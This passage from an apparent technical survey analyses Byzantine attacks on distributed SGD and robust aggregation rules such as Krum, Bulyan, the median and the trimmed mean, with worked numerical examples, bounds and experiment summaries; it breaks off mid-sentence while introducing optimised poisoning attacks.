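In the ten-worker example, B = 0 and m = 0.04(1 + c)². Training stalls at c = 4, where m = 1. At c = 5, m is 1.44, and under the bound the loss can rise by at most 0.22η‖∇f‖² per step. With η = 0.1 that is 0.022x², and the actual rise is 0.0202x².

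The bound is a poor guide to training speed. At c = 1 it implies 19% more steps, while the example needs 70% more. They differ because the bound has to hold for step sizes as large as 1/L, and honest training with smaller step sizes converges much faster than its own bound guarantees.

An attacker that cannot send arbitrary vectors can create only a limited floor. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study data poisoning with false labels and assume that the poisoned gradients stay within a distance A of the true gradient. Since e = δ(p − ∇f), the error is at most δA and the floor is of order δ²A², or about A²/100 when a tenth of the workers are poisoned. Their theorem, which also covers gradient noise and worker momentum, holds even if most workers are poisoned.

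The assumption is reasonable for some models. For softmax regression with K classes and non-negative inputs, Peng and colleagues prove that A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input vector on any worker. They also tested averaging with ten workers, one of which had flipped labels. When all workers had similar data, averaging was visibly less accurate than robust rules for softmax regression on MNIST, but stayed close to the attack-free result for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. When the workers' data differed greatly, averaging beat the robust rules.

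The proof by Blanchard and colleagues, which needs vectors of unlimited length, therefore overstates the risk from data poisoning.

### Constant false vectors

Suppose the two Byzantine workers in the ten-worker example send the same number v at every step. The average gradient is then 0.8x + 0.2v, which is zero at x = −v/4. If v = −20, training settles at x = 5 with a loss of 12.5. The honest workers still report a gradient of 5 there, but the two false values cancel it in the average. The attacker can make the model settle at any point x* by sending −4x*. It needs to know roughly where the honest optimum lies, but it doesn't need to see the honest gradients.

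As with any constant error, the step size affects only how soon x reaches that point. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) derives the same pattern without an attacker, for a quadratic loss whose gradient estimates have a constant bias.

A false vector moves the model farther where the loss has less curvature. For f(x) = μx²/2, the resting point is −v/(4μ), so the same vector moves the model ten times as far in a direction with a tenth of the curvature. Ajalloeian and Stich prove a floor of B²/(2μ) on the remaining loss (the current loss minus its minimum) for a constant error of length B, provided that ‖∇f‖² is always at least 2μ times the remaining loss.

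Without such a condition, a constant error can make the loss diverge even though the bound on the gradient still holds. Their example is a loss that is curved between −1 and 1 and rises in a straight line outside that interval, so its gradient never exceeds 1. If eight of ten workers send the true gradient of 1 and the other two send −9, the average for x > 1 is (8 − 18)/10 = −1. Each step then increases x by η, for any step size η > 0, so the loss grows without limit while the true gradient stays at 1.

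A constant vector can also be harmless. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, four or eight of the 20 workers sent a vector with 100 in every entry, and plain SGD still worked. They attribute this to the structure of softmax regression, which computes one score per class and compares them. A false vector with identical entries moves all the scores by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same.

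### Random noise

Byzantine workers may instead send random vectors that average to zero. To cover this case, split the aggregation error into its average, the bias, and a random remainder with variance V. *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (2021) proves the bound above with an extra term of (Lη²/2)V per step. Over T steps,

average of E‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + average of ‖bias‖² + ηLV.

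The step size multiplies the noise term but not the bias term. If two of ten workers are Byzantine and each adds independent noise of variance s² to its correct gradient, the bias is zero and V rises by 2s²/100. With σ = 1 and s = 10, the attack raises V from 0.1 to 2.1.

On the loss x²/2, the expected loss then settles at about 0.055 with η = 0.1 and at about 0.005 with η = 0.01. However, with the smaller step size, x needs 459 steps instead of 44 to fall from 10 to 0.1 when there is no noise.

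With the best step size for a run of T steps, the noise bound is proportional to √(V/T), so the number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to V. Noise with s = 10 multiplies the number of steps by 21, and noise with s = 100 multiplies it by about 2,000. In theory this attack only slows training, but the attacker chooses s, and few operators could train for 2,000 times as long.

Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that plain SGD failed, again with a hand-tuned step size, when four or eight of the 20 workers sent random entries with a standard deviation of 10,000. Even four attackers produced a typical error of 1,000 in each entry of the average.

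### What a lower learning rate can repair

Let G be the vector that averaging returns. Before the simplification for η ≤ 1/L, the smoothness inequality reads

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η⟨∇f, G⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖G‖².

As η falls, the last term shrinks faster than the one before it, so any step size below 2⟨∇f, G⟩/(L‖G‖²) lowers the loss if the inner product is positive, while small steps raise it if the inner product is negative. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) therefore argue in *Fall of Empires* that the inner product matters more than the distance between G and the true gradient, and they call an aggregation rule Byzantine-tolerant only if the expected inner product is never negative.

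A lower learning rate can compensate for an aggregate that points in the right direction but is too large. Suppose one of ten workers sends 100 times the true gradient and the other nine send the true gradient. The average is then 10.9 times the true gradient. On the loss x²/2 with learning rate η = 0.5, each step multiplies x by −4.45, so training diverges. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by −0.09, and training converges faster than it would without the attack. The lower rate works only while the attacker keeps the multiple fixed, since a multiple of 1,000 would make training diverge again.

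Roberts and Smyth (2022) prove in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD with a gradually falling learning rate reaches a stationary point if the inner product is always at least a fixed share of ‖∇f‖² and the expected square of G stays within a fixed multiple of an honest gradient's. The scaling attack with c = 1 meets the inner-product condition with a share of 0.6.

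A constant false vector violates this condition near the optimum, where the true gradient becomes smaller than the error. Xie and colleagues note that any error that is merely bounded can reverse the direction of G more easily as training approaches a stationary point. Lowering the learning rate cannot help there. *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026), which analyses biased gradients caused by missing data, finds that as step sizes fall, the effect of the starting point fades but an error of the order of the squared bias remains.

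Lowering the learning rate also cannot correct the direction of a reversed gradient. At c = 5 in the ten-worker example, x doubles every 35 steps with η = 0.1 and every 347 steps with η = 0.01. With a schedule of η = 0.1/√t, which falls to 0.001 by step 10,000, x still grows about 53-fold over those steps. To prevent this growth, the learning rate would have to fall so fast that honest training would stop as well.

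An attacker must sustain the bias it adds to the gradients to keep the error from vanishing. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) reports an experiment that added noise and a bias to every gradient. A constant bias left an error that never vanished, whereas a bias that shrank as t^(−1/4) at step t gave the same convergence rate as no bias. The square of that bias shrinks as t^(−1/2), as fast as the noise term, so the bias no longer limits the convergence rate. A bias that shrank only as t^(−1/8) still slowed convergence, to a rate of t^(−1/4).

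## Robust aggregation rules and the error they leave

Under plain averaging, the aggregation error grows with the length of the false vectors. Robust aggregation rules prevent this by comparing the workers' vectors before combining them. They still leave some error, though less, and most of them slow or bias training even when there is no attack.

### How the rules work

Suppose seven workers, one of them Byzantine, each send a gradient with a single entry. The six honest workers send 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, which average 1. The Byzantine worker sends 1,000, so the plain average of all seven is 143.7.

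Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each entry of the gradient separately. The coordinate-wise median is the middle of the n values, which is 1.2 here. The trimmed mean removes the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest. Here it drops 1,000 and 0.3 and returns 1.14. Sending a million instead of a thousand changes neither result, because only the rank of the false value matters. The attacker can still lower both results by sending a very low value instead. If it sends −1,000, the median is 0.9 and the trimmed mean is 0.88.

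The geometric median is computed from whole vectors, as the point with the smallest sum of distances to all n of them. For vectors with a single entry, it is the ordinary median. Moving the point one unit towards a vector reduces that vector's term in the sum by at most one, so a vector a million units away has no more influence than a nearby one. The plain average minimises the sum of squared distances, so one distant vector can move it arbitrarily far.

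Krum returns one of the workers' own vectors. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding workers can defeat a simpler rule, which chooses the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest workers all send 1, one Byzantine worker sends 1,000 and the other sends 112, the average of all ten values. Under this rule, the server would choose 112, because its sum of squared distances is about 887,000, compared with about 1,010,000 for each honest value.

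To prevent this, Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to only its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the lowest score. In the ten-worker example, every honest vector scores zero. In the seven-worker example, the value 1.2 wins with a score of 0.51, while 1,000 scores about four million. A false vector can win only if no honest vector scores lower. At least n − 2b − 2 of those neighbours are honest, so a winning false vector has to lie close to honest vectors.

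Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. In the seven-worker example, it returns 1.025 with m = 4 and exactly the honest mean with m = 6.

Bulyan adds a second stage to Krum. The version in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) runs Krum repeatedly, moving the selected vector to a shortlist each time, until the shortlist holds n − 2b − 2 vectors. In each entry, it then averages the n − 4b − 2 shortlisted values closest to their median. Honest vectors must outnumber false ones on the shortlist, so the shortlist must hold at least 2b + 1 vectors, which requires n ≥ 4b + 3. With seven workers, the shortlist holds three vectors and Bulyan returns 1.2.

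Bulyan's second stage addresses a weakness of rules that compare total distances. Suppose a gradient has a million entries, each with an honest standard deviation of 1. Two honest vectors are then about 1,414 apart. A false vector that matches the honest mean except in one entry, where it is wrong by 1,000, is also about 1,414 from the honest vectors, so its distance does not distinguish it from them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this as a leeway of order √d for a model with d parameters. The second stage removes this leeway by checking each entry.

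### What robust rules cost without an attacker

Robust rules lose part of the linear speedup that averaging provides. Krum uses one gradient and discards the others, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues put its slowdown at up to a factor of n. In the earlier example where sixteen workers needed 625 steps, Krum could need 10,000. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that multi-Bulyan, which combines Multi-Krum with Bulyan, runs at about (n − 2b)/n of the speed of averaging. With 25 workers and b = 5, that is 60%. For normally distributed noise and many workers, the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so it needs about 57% more steps.

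Besides slowing training, some robust aggregation rules converge to the wrong point even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of gradient noise that is always at least 1 and has a long upper tail, with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26. If the loss is x²/2, whose gradient is x, and each worker reports x plus this noise minus 1.5, the reports are correct on average, but their median is close to x − 0.24. Training with the median therefore settles near x = 0.24 instead of zero, and adding workers does not lower this error floor.

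An experiment confirmed the problem on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest workers each computed gradients from one example at a time. Most gradients came from the two most common classes, and the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum ignored the rest. Accuracy stopped at about 75%, the share of those two classes in the data. The trimmed mean was not limited in this way, because it still averages some of the less common gradients.

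Larger batches reduce this bias, since averages of many examples are more symmetric. Yin and colleagues analyze n workers that each compute a gradient on all N of their data points. Without attackers, the error of the trimmed mean is of order 1/√(nN), while the median has an additional term of order 1/N. With N = 100 and n = 10,000, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.01, so the bias is the larger term. Karimireddy and colleagues consider median-type rules adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, but advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks.

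The rules also take more computation on the server. Krum and Multi-Krum compare every pair of vectors, so doubling the number of workers quadruples their computation, while the median's only doubles.

### A limit set by the honest workers

To compare the rules, theorists need a definition of robustness that holds for any false vectors. Let F be the output of the rule and ḡ the mean of the honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if, for every δ up to some maximum,

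E‖F − ḡ‖² ≤ c δ ρ²,

where c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. If the honest vectors are independent and have variance σ², then ρ² is at most 2σ². The error must be zero if there are no Byzantine workers or if all honest vectors are identical. Krum and the median fail the first of these requirements, since they do not return the average even when every worker is honest.

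Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a closely related definition that also covers such rules. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if

‖F − ḡ‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the honest vectors from ḡ)

for any n vectors and any choice of n − b of them as the honest ones.

No rule can have a coefficient below b/(n − 2b). Suppose n − b workers send 0 and b workers send 1. If the workers that sent 0 are honest, the honest variance is zero and the rule must return 0. The same messages could also come from honest workers of whom b sent 1 and n − 2b sent 0, with the Byzantine workers sending 0. The rule still returns 0, but the honest mean is now b/(n − b), so the squared error is b/(n − 2b) times the honest variance. With two Byzantine workers among ten, the coefficient is at least 1/3.

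The definition turns the descent bound from the analysis of plain averaging into a guarantee. That bound limits the average of ‖∇f‖² to 2Δ/(ηT) plus the average of ‖e‖². Here e consists of the rule's error F − ḡ and the honest sampling error ḡ − ∇f. If all workers draw from the same data, the expected square of the first is at most κσ² and that of the second at most σ²/(n − b). Since the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares,

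average of E‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2κσ² + 2σ²/(n − b).

The bound does not depend on the length of the false vectors, so it limits the damage from a vector a million times too long just as it does for one that blends in. The last two terms are proportional to the honest variance σ², so quadrupling the batch size cuts them to a quarter. Smaller steps can average out the last term, which is ordinary noise, but not the κ term, because the attacker can push in the same direction at every step.

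If every honest worker computed the exact gradient of the same loss, the error would be zero. When the workers' data differ, their gradients differ even when computed exactly. For that case, Allouah and colleagues prove a bound on ‖∇f‖² that approaches 4κζ² as T grows.

Knowing more about the noise allows a tighter error bound. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a squared error of order δρ² is unavoidable when only the spread of the honest vectors is known. Yin and colleagues assume that extreme values are rare, and their trimmed mean then leaves a squared error proportional to δ². If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, the factor δ is 0.1 and δ² is 0.01.

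### Why a positive inner product is too much to ask

Blanchard and colleagues had started from a stricter requirement, essentially the inner-product condition that Roberts and Smyth later used in their convergence proof. A rule that always met this requirement would leave no error floor.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum meets the condition if ‖∇f‖ > kσ, where

k² = 2 [n − b + (b(n − b − 2) + b²(n − b − 1)) / (n − 2b − 2)].

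With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, k = 6, so on the loss x²/2 with σ = 1 the guarantee covers only x > 6. Plain gradient descent that starts at x = 10 with η = 0.1 leaves this region after five steps. Extending the guarantee to x = 1 would require batches more than 36 times as large, and extending it to x = 0.1 would require batches more than 3,600 times as large. With 100 workers and the same Byzantine fraction, k rises to 36.

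Part of this is an artefact of the proof. The coefficient κ limits the distance between Krum's expected output and the true gradient to √κ σ, so the inner product is positive whenever ‖∇f‖ exceeds √κ σ. When a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, the best current bound on κ for Krum is 7.8, which gives a threshold of 2.8σ with either 10 or 100 workers.

The seven-worker example shows why no proof can remove the threshold altogether. If all the honest values are 0.9 lower, their mean is 0.1 and their spread is unchanged. If the Byzantine worker then sends −1,000, the trimmed mean is −0.02. The false vector shifts the result by −0.12 in both cases, which was harmless when the honest mean was 1 but now reverses the direction of the update. Any bounded error can cause such a reversal more easily late in training, because the gradient shrinks while mini-batch noise usually does not.

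The older convergence theorems avoided this error by assuming that the noise shrinks with the gradient. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, list Krum and Bulyan among the methods whose proofs need this assumption, and say that it often fails in practice. The assumption is plausible for a model that fits every training example perfectly, since each example's gradient is then zero at the optimum. For other models, the guarantee based on κ is weaker but holds for the whole run.

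### The 2026 analysis of Multi-Krum

Allouah and colleagues derived values of κ for the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, but not for Multi-Krum, which practitioners often prefer to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues derived one for Multi-Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). They also noted that the 2023 definition does not give each rule a single κ, because a rule that satisfies it with κ = 3 also satisfies it with κ = 5. They therefore defined κ* as the smallest value that works, which is the worst ratio of squared error to honest spread over all possible inputs. They call κ* an optimal measure of robustness, though users might also want properties other than closeness to the honest mean.

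For Krum, they prove that κ* is at most (√2 + 1)² (n − b)/(n − 2b). The factor (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83, compared with the factor of 6 that Allouah and colleagues had. Both groups analysed a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original.

Krum's worst-case error does not approach zero as the Byzantine fraction shrinks. When 49 of 100 workers send 1 and the other 51 send 0, Krum returns 0. If ten of the workers that sent 0 are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0.54 and the squared error is 1.2 times the honest variance. With a single Byzantine worker, the ratio is still close to 1. The median also returns 0 in this example, so it has the same error.

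For Multi-Krum, Bareilles and colleagues found an upper bound that is the same as Krum's for small m and then falls as the rule averages more vectors. With 100 workers and ten Byzantine, it starts to fall at m = 39. It is lowest at m = n − b, where

κ* ≤ (n − b)/(n − 2b) × (√((n − 2b)/(n − b)) + √(2b/(n − b)) + b/(n − b))².

Their lower bound for this setting is 4b/(n − 2b), provided that n > 3b. It comes from examples like one in which ten honest workers send −1, eighty send 0 and ten Byzantine workers send slightly less than 1. The false vectors are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s, so Multi-Krum keeps them and discards the −1s. It returns about 1/9, although the honest mean is −1/9.

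The table gives the lower and upper bounds on κ* that follow from these results for 100 workers. The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | 10 Byzantine workers | 1 Byzantine worker |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.13 to 0.84 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Median and geometric median | 1.20 to 5.06 | 0.98 to 4.08 |
| Krum | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.98 to 5.89 |
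| Multi-Krum, m = n − b | 0.50 to 2.62 | 0.04 to 1.33 |

With ten Byzantine workers, the guaranteed error floor for Multi-Krum is about 2.5 times lower than Krum's. This agrees with several experiments cited by Bareilles and colleagues, in which Multi-Krum was both faster and more robust. The ranges for Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean overlap with ten Byzantine workers, so we can't tell from them which rule is better. With one Byzantine worker, Multi-Krum's upper bound is over 30 times its lower bound. The upper bound is certainly loose for small b. When b = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is plain averaging and its true coefficient is 0, but the formula gives 1.

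Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that Multi-Krum meets the stronger kind of guarantee, which holds for any honest vectors regardless of how long the gradient is. They describe it as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which needs qualifying because El-Mhamdi and colleagues had already claimed a proof in 2019 for Blanchard's inner-product condition. With the new guarantee, the convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues also covers Multi-Krum. Their coefficients for the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median remain valid upper bounds, but how far they lie above κ* is an open problem.

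## Attacks hidden within the spread of honest gradients

Robust rules restrict the attacker to a range set by the spread of the honest gradients. A false vector within that spread resembles an honest one, so a rule that compares the vectors from a single step cannot reliably remove it. The best-known attacks on robust rules use such vectors.

### ALIE: a small shift in every entry

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, questioned the assumption behind the earlier attacks and defences that an attacker has to make large changes. In their attack, ALIE, the attacker estimates the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the honest gradients in each entry j. Every Byzantine worker then sends

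μⱼ − zσⱼ

in each entry, with the same z throughout. Baruch and colleagues write the shift with a plus sign because their workers send updated parameters, and raising a parameter has the same effect as lowering its gradient.

They choose z so that the false value becomes the median. A majority of n workers is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker supplies b of these, so it needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − b honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out than the false one. If the noise is normally distributed, a fraction Φ(z) of honest values lies less than z standard deviations above the mean, and by symmetry the same holds below it. The attacker takes the largest z for which

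Φ(z) < (n − s)/n.

With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, s is 2, the fraction is 0.96 and z is 1.75. With 12 out of 51, s is 14 and z is about 0.6. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues uses a stricter formula that counts only honest workers in the fraction, which gives z values of 1.43 and 0.36 for the same two cases.

The shift has the same sign at every step, regardless of the true gradient. ALIE weakens or reverses the step where the true gradient is positive and lengthens it where the gradient is negative. It therefore acts like the constant false vectors that create an error floor under plain averaging, except that its size scales with the noise in the honest gradients.

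A distance test does not catch the shift either. Let σ² be the total variance of an honest gradient over all its entries. In a model with many parameters, two honest workers' deviations from the mean are nearly perpendicular, so their vectors are about √2 σ apart. The ALIE vector lies zσ from the honest mean, so it is about √(1 + z²) σ from each honest vector. For z < 1, it is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another.

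Krum makes this worse, because identical false vectors are one another's nearest neighbours. With 51 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and z = 1, Krum scores each vector by summing its squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. For a false vector, nine of these are exact copies at distance zero and 30 are honest vectors at a squared distance of 2σ², so its score is 60σ². An honest vector scores 39 × 2σ² = 78σ², so Krum selects a false one. By the same estimate, Krum selects the false vector even from a single Byzantine worker if z is below 1.

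### A worked example with nine workers

Suppose seven honest workers report −1.2, −0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.6 for one entry of the gradient. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is about 0.88. Two Byzantine workers send μ − 0.5σ, which is about −0.24. In order, the nine values are

−1.2, −0.6, −0.24, −0.24, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.6.

The median is the fifth value, −0.1. The honest mean is positive, so a step based on the median goes uphill. The plain mean of all nine values is about 0.10, which halves the step but keeps its direction.

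The next table compares this attack with a crude one in which both Byzantine workers send −10.

| Rule | Both send −0.24 | Both send −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.10 | −2.07 |
| Median | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Krum | −0.1 | −0.1 or 0.5 (a tie) |

Under the mild attack, plain averaging gives the best result of the four. Its error is δzσ, which shrinks as the shift does. The median's error is the same for any two false values at or below −0.1. Robust rules also discard or ignore the honest values 1.0 and 1.6, which offset the false ones in the plain mean.

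The comparison holds beyond these nine numbers. With many workers, normal noise and the same Byzantine fraction of 2/9, the median shifts by about 0.37σ once z reaches 0.37, and raising z further does not shift it more. The mean shifts by 0.22zσ, so it is more accurate than the median until z reaches about 1.65. An attacker can exceed that value if the server averages, so this result does not justify averaging. But a robust rule chosen to withstand the worst vectors can do worse than plain averaging when the vectors are mild.

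The example's shift of 0.5σ is larger than either formula gives for nine workers, two of them Byzantine. The original formula gives z ≈ 0.43, and the median is still −0.1. The stricter one gives z ≈ 0.18, so the false value is about 0.04 and becomes the median, which leaves a fifth of the honest step.

The honest values are also very noisy relative to their mean. With batches 16 times as large, the standard deviation would be a quarter as large, and the same attack would leave a median of about 0.125. ALIE can reverse a step only when the gradient is small compared with the noise, as it usually is late in training.

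### IPM against the median and Krum

In inner product manipulation (IPM), Byzantine workers send −ε times the honest mean. Xie and colleagues, who introduced the attack, showed that the most effective ε depends on the aggregation rule.

The median is most vulnerable to a large ε. With n = 2b + 1 workers and all b false values below every honest one, the median is the smallest honest value. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the false values are −4 and −2, so the honest mean is 0.1 but the median is −0.1. They prove that the expected median is at least σ/√(n − b − 1) below the true gradient, where σ is the noise in that entry. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, that is 0.29σ. This bound holds for every noise distribution, and the gap can be much larger. With normal noise, the smallest of 13 honest values is on average 1.67σ below the true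 gradient. If the true gradient is positive but smaller than the gap, the expected median is negative.

Even at ε = 0, where the Byzantine workers send zeros, the median makes no progress when 12 of the 25 workers are Byzantine. The median of 12 zeros and 13 honest values is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign.

Krum rejects long vectors, so the attacker needs a small ε against it. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three false values of −0.1. Each false value has two copies at distance zero and two honest values close by. Its Krum score is 0.0244, while the lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1 although the honest mean is 0.22. The plain mean of all nine values is 0.11.

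The distance estimate used for ALIE also shows how ε limits the attack. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, Krum selects a false vector if (1 + ε)‖∇f‖ is below about 3.3σ. With ε = 0.1, the attack succeeds once the gradient is shorter than about 3σ, but with ε = 10 the gradient must be shorter than about 0.3σ. However, a reversed step with ε = 0.1 does less damage, because it is only a tenth of the normal length.

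Xie and colleagues also prove that Krum fails under IPM when there are more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, their vectors are distinct and each lies no further from their mean than the length of that mean, and ε is small enough relative to the gaps between the vectors. This requires more than 20 honest workers for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Krum failed in their experiments with 14 honest workers.

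### A leeway that grows with the size of the model

ALIE spreads its error over all the entries of the gradient. A year earlier, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) described an attack that puts the whole error into one entry. The attacker sends the honest mean with γ added to that entry, and looks for the largest γ that the aggregation rule accepts.

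The calculation for Krum takes a few lines. Suppose the model has d parameters and each entry of an honest gradient has standard deviation s. Two honest vectors then have a squared distance of about 2ds², while the false vector has a squared distance of ds² + γ² from each honest one. In the tightest case that Krum allows, n = 2b + 3, it counts b + 1 neighbours. The false vector has b − 1 identical copies, so only two of its neighbours are honest, and its score is 2(ds² + γ²). An honest vector scores about 2(b + 1)ds². The false vector wins if

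γ < s√(bd).

Bulyan's second stage addresses the leeway of √d. El Mhamdi and colleagues also find a factor of √b for Krum, which arises because the false vectors match one another. In their MNIST network of about 80,000 parameters, an attacker with 27 Byzantine workers could shift one entry by nearly 1,500 times its normal noise.

The result does not contradict the guarantees based on the robustness coefficient κ. Since the total noise is σ = s√d, the largest shift is √b σ, or 5.2σ with 27 Byzantine workers. The best current bound on κ for Krum allows an error of up to about 7.6σ in that setting. The guarantee limits the length of the error vector but does not limit how the error is distributed among the parameters.

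El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on Krum and on the medoid, which is the submitted vector with the smallest sum of distances to the others. On MNIST, with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers, they attacked only during the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Neither rule recovered a useful model in the following 950 epochs. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers and a continuous attack, Krum's accuracy was 33% lower by epoch 1,000 and the medoid produced no useful model.

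The learning rate η also mattered. In another MNIST test, with 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, the two rules failed at an initial rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack, but training was slower than necessary. Shifting one gradient entry by γ moves the corresponding parameter by ηγ, so a smaller η keeps the model closer to where honest training would take it.

Bulyan, which the same paper introduced as the remedy, matched the attack-free average in these tests. It limits the error in each entry to the order of σ/√d, but all d entries can still have small errors. If every entry is wrong by zσ/√d, the whole vector is wrong by zσ, which is the kind of error ALIE produces.

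### Convergence to a bad model

In the MNIST test, training did not diverge after the attack ended. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the loss, arguing that the poisoned entry pushed the parameters into a region that honest training rarely reaches. SGD then converged there, as the theorems guarantee, but to a poor model.

An attacker can also keep training at a point that it would otherwise leave. In 2019, Yin and colleagues described a saddle-point attack, in which Byzantine workers create a false minimum near a saddle point of the loss. The following example shows how little force this needs. Let

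f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4.

The gradient is zero at (0, 0), but that point is a saddle. The minima are at y = 1 and y = −1, where the loss is −0.25. With η = 0.1, gradient descent from y = 0.01 gets close to y = 1 in about 70 steps, because the gradient −y + y³ pushes y away from zero.

If the attacker adds an aggregation error of 2y to this entry, the update uses y + y³, which pulls y back to zero, and training settles at the saddle with a loss of 0. At y = 0.01 the required error is 0.02. If the server averages ten workers and two are Byzantine, each Byzantine worker needs to send only 0.09, which would be invisible among honest gradients with a standard deviation of 1.

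This attack does not count as a failure under the usual convergence theorems, which measure progress by ‖∇f‖², because the true gradient at the saddle is zero. However, if the rule keeps the error below 0.1, the attacker can hold y only within about 0.1 of zero, and a random disturbance that carries y further lets training escape. Yin and colleagues based their defence on such disturbances.

### The experiments of 2019

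Baruch and colleagues used 51 workers to train two small networks, one with a single hidden layer for classifying MNIST digits and a convolutional one with about a million parameters for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the networks reached 96.1% and 59.6% accuracy, respectively.

First they shifted the vectors of all 51 workers, with no defence, to see how large a shift the models could bear.

| Shift z | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
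|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

They attribute the difference between the data sets to task difficulty. Honest workers' gradients soon become similar on MNIST, which leaves attackers little spread to exploit, but vary more on CIFAR-10.

The attack on the MNIST model used 12 of the 51 workers, with z = 1.5. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and a form of trimmed mean that averages the values nearest to the median. Plain averaging did best, because the 12 false vectors moved the average by only 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36 standard deviations.

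The CIFAR-10 experiments used z = 1 and made a fifth of the workers Byzantine. The reported accuracy losses must be percentages of the original 59.6% accuracy, since Krum's loss was 66%.

| Rule | Loss of accuracy | Remaining accuracy (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine. Baruch and colleagues report the best accuracy each run reached, so the final models may have been worse.

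These shifts were larger than the formula allows. For 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, it gives about 0.6, less than half the value Baruch and colleagues used on MNIST. The larger value makes sense against Bulyan, whose second stage works on a shortlist of 27 vectors. If all 12 false vectors reach that shortlist, the formula gives 1.45. Krum's failure at z = 1.5 is harder to explain. The distance estimate puts the limit for this setting at about 1.36, but Krum still selected the false vectors, so real gradients do not have the equal, perpendicular deviations that the estimate assumes.

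Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 50 images, and averaged the results of ten runs. After some epochs of normal training, they started the attack, replacing a random set of workers with Byzantine ones at each step. They used 12 Byzantine workers to test the median and 11 to test Krum.

The median failed at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10 and made no progress at ε = 0. It withstood ε = −10, where the false vectors point in the same direction as the honest mean. Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10.

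Xie and colleagues use these results to explain why the defenses did better in earlier tests. Blanchard's group attacked Krum with a very long reversed vector, which corresponds to a large ε. Yin's group attacked the median by flipping labels, which probably placed false values on both sides of the honest ones, where they largely cancel out.

Both sets of experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Nearly half of the workers were Byzantine in the tests by Xie and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 model of Baruch and colleagues was weak even without an attack. But the experiments showed that a proof of bounded error alone is little evidence that the trained model will be accurate.

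### Attacks optimised against a known rule

ALIE and IPM follow fixed formulas, but an attacker that knows the aggregation rule can instead search for the vector that does the most damage under that rule. In the example with nine workers, the ALIE value of −0.24 leaves the trimmed mean at 0.02, which still points the right way. An attacker that knows the rule can send any values below −1.2 and bring the trimmed mean down to −0.24, because the rule then removes the two false values together with the two highest honest ones.

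*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* turned this search into an optimisation problem that the attacker solves in every round. Let w be the model that the server would compute without an attack and w′ the model it computes with one. Let sⱼ be +1 if parameter j would have risen in this round and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker chooses its vectors to maximise

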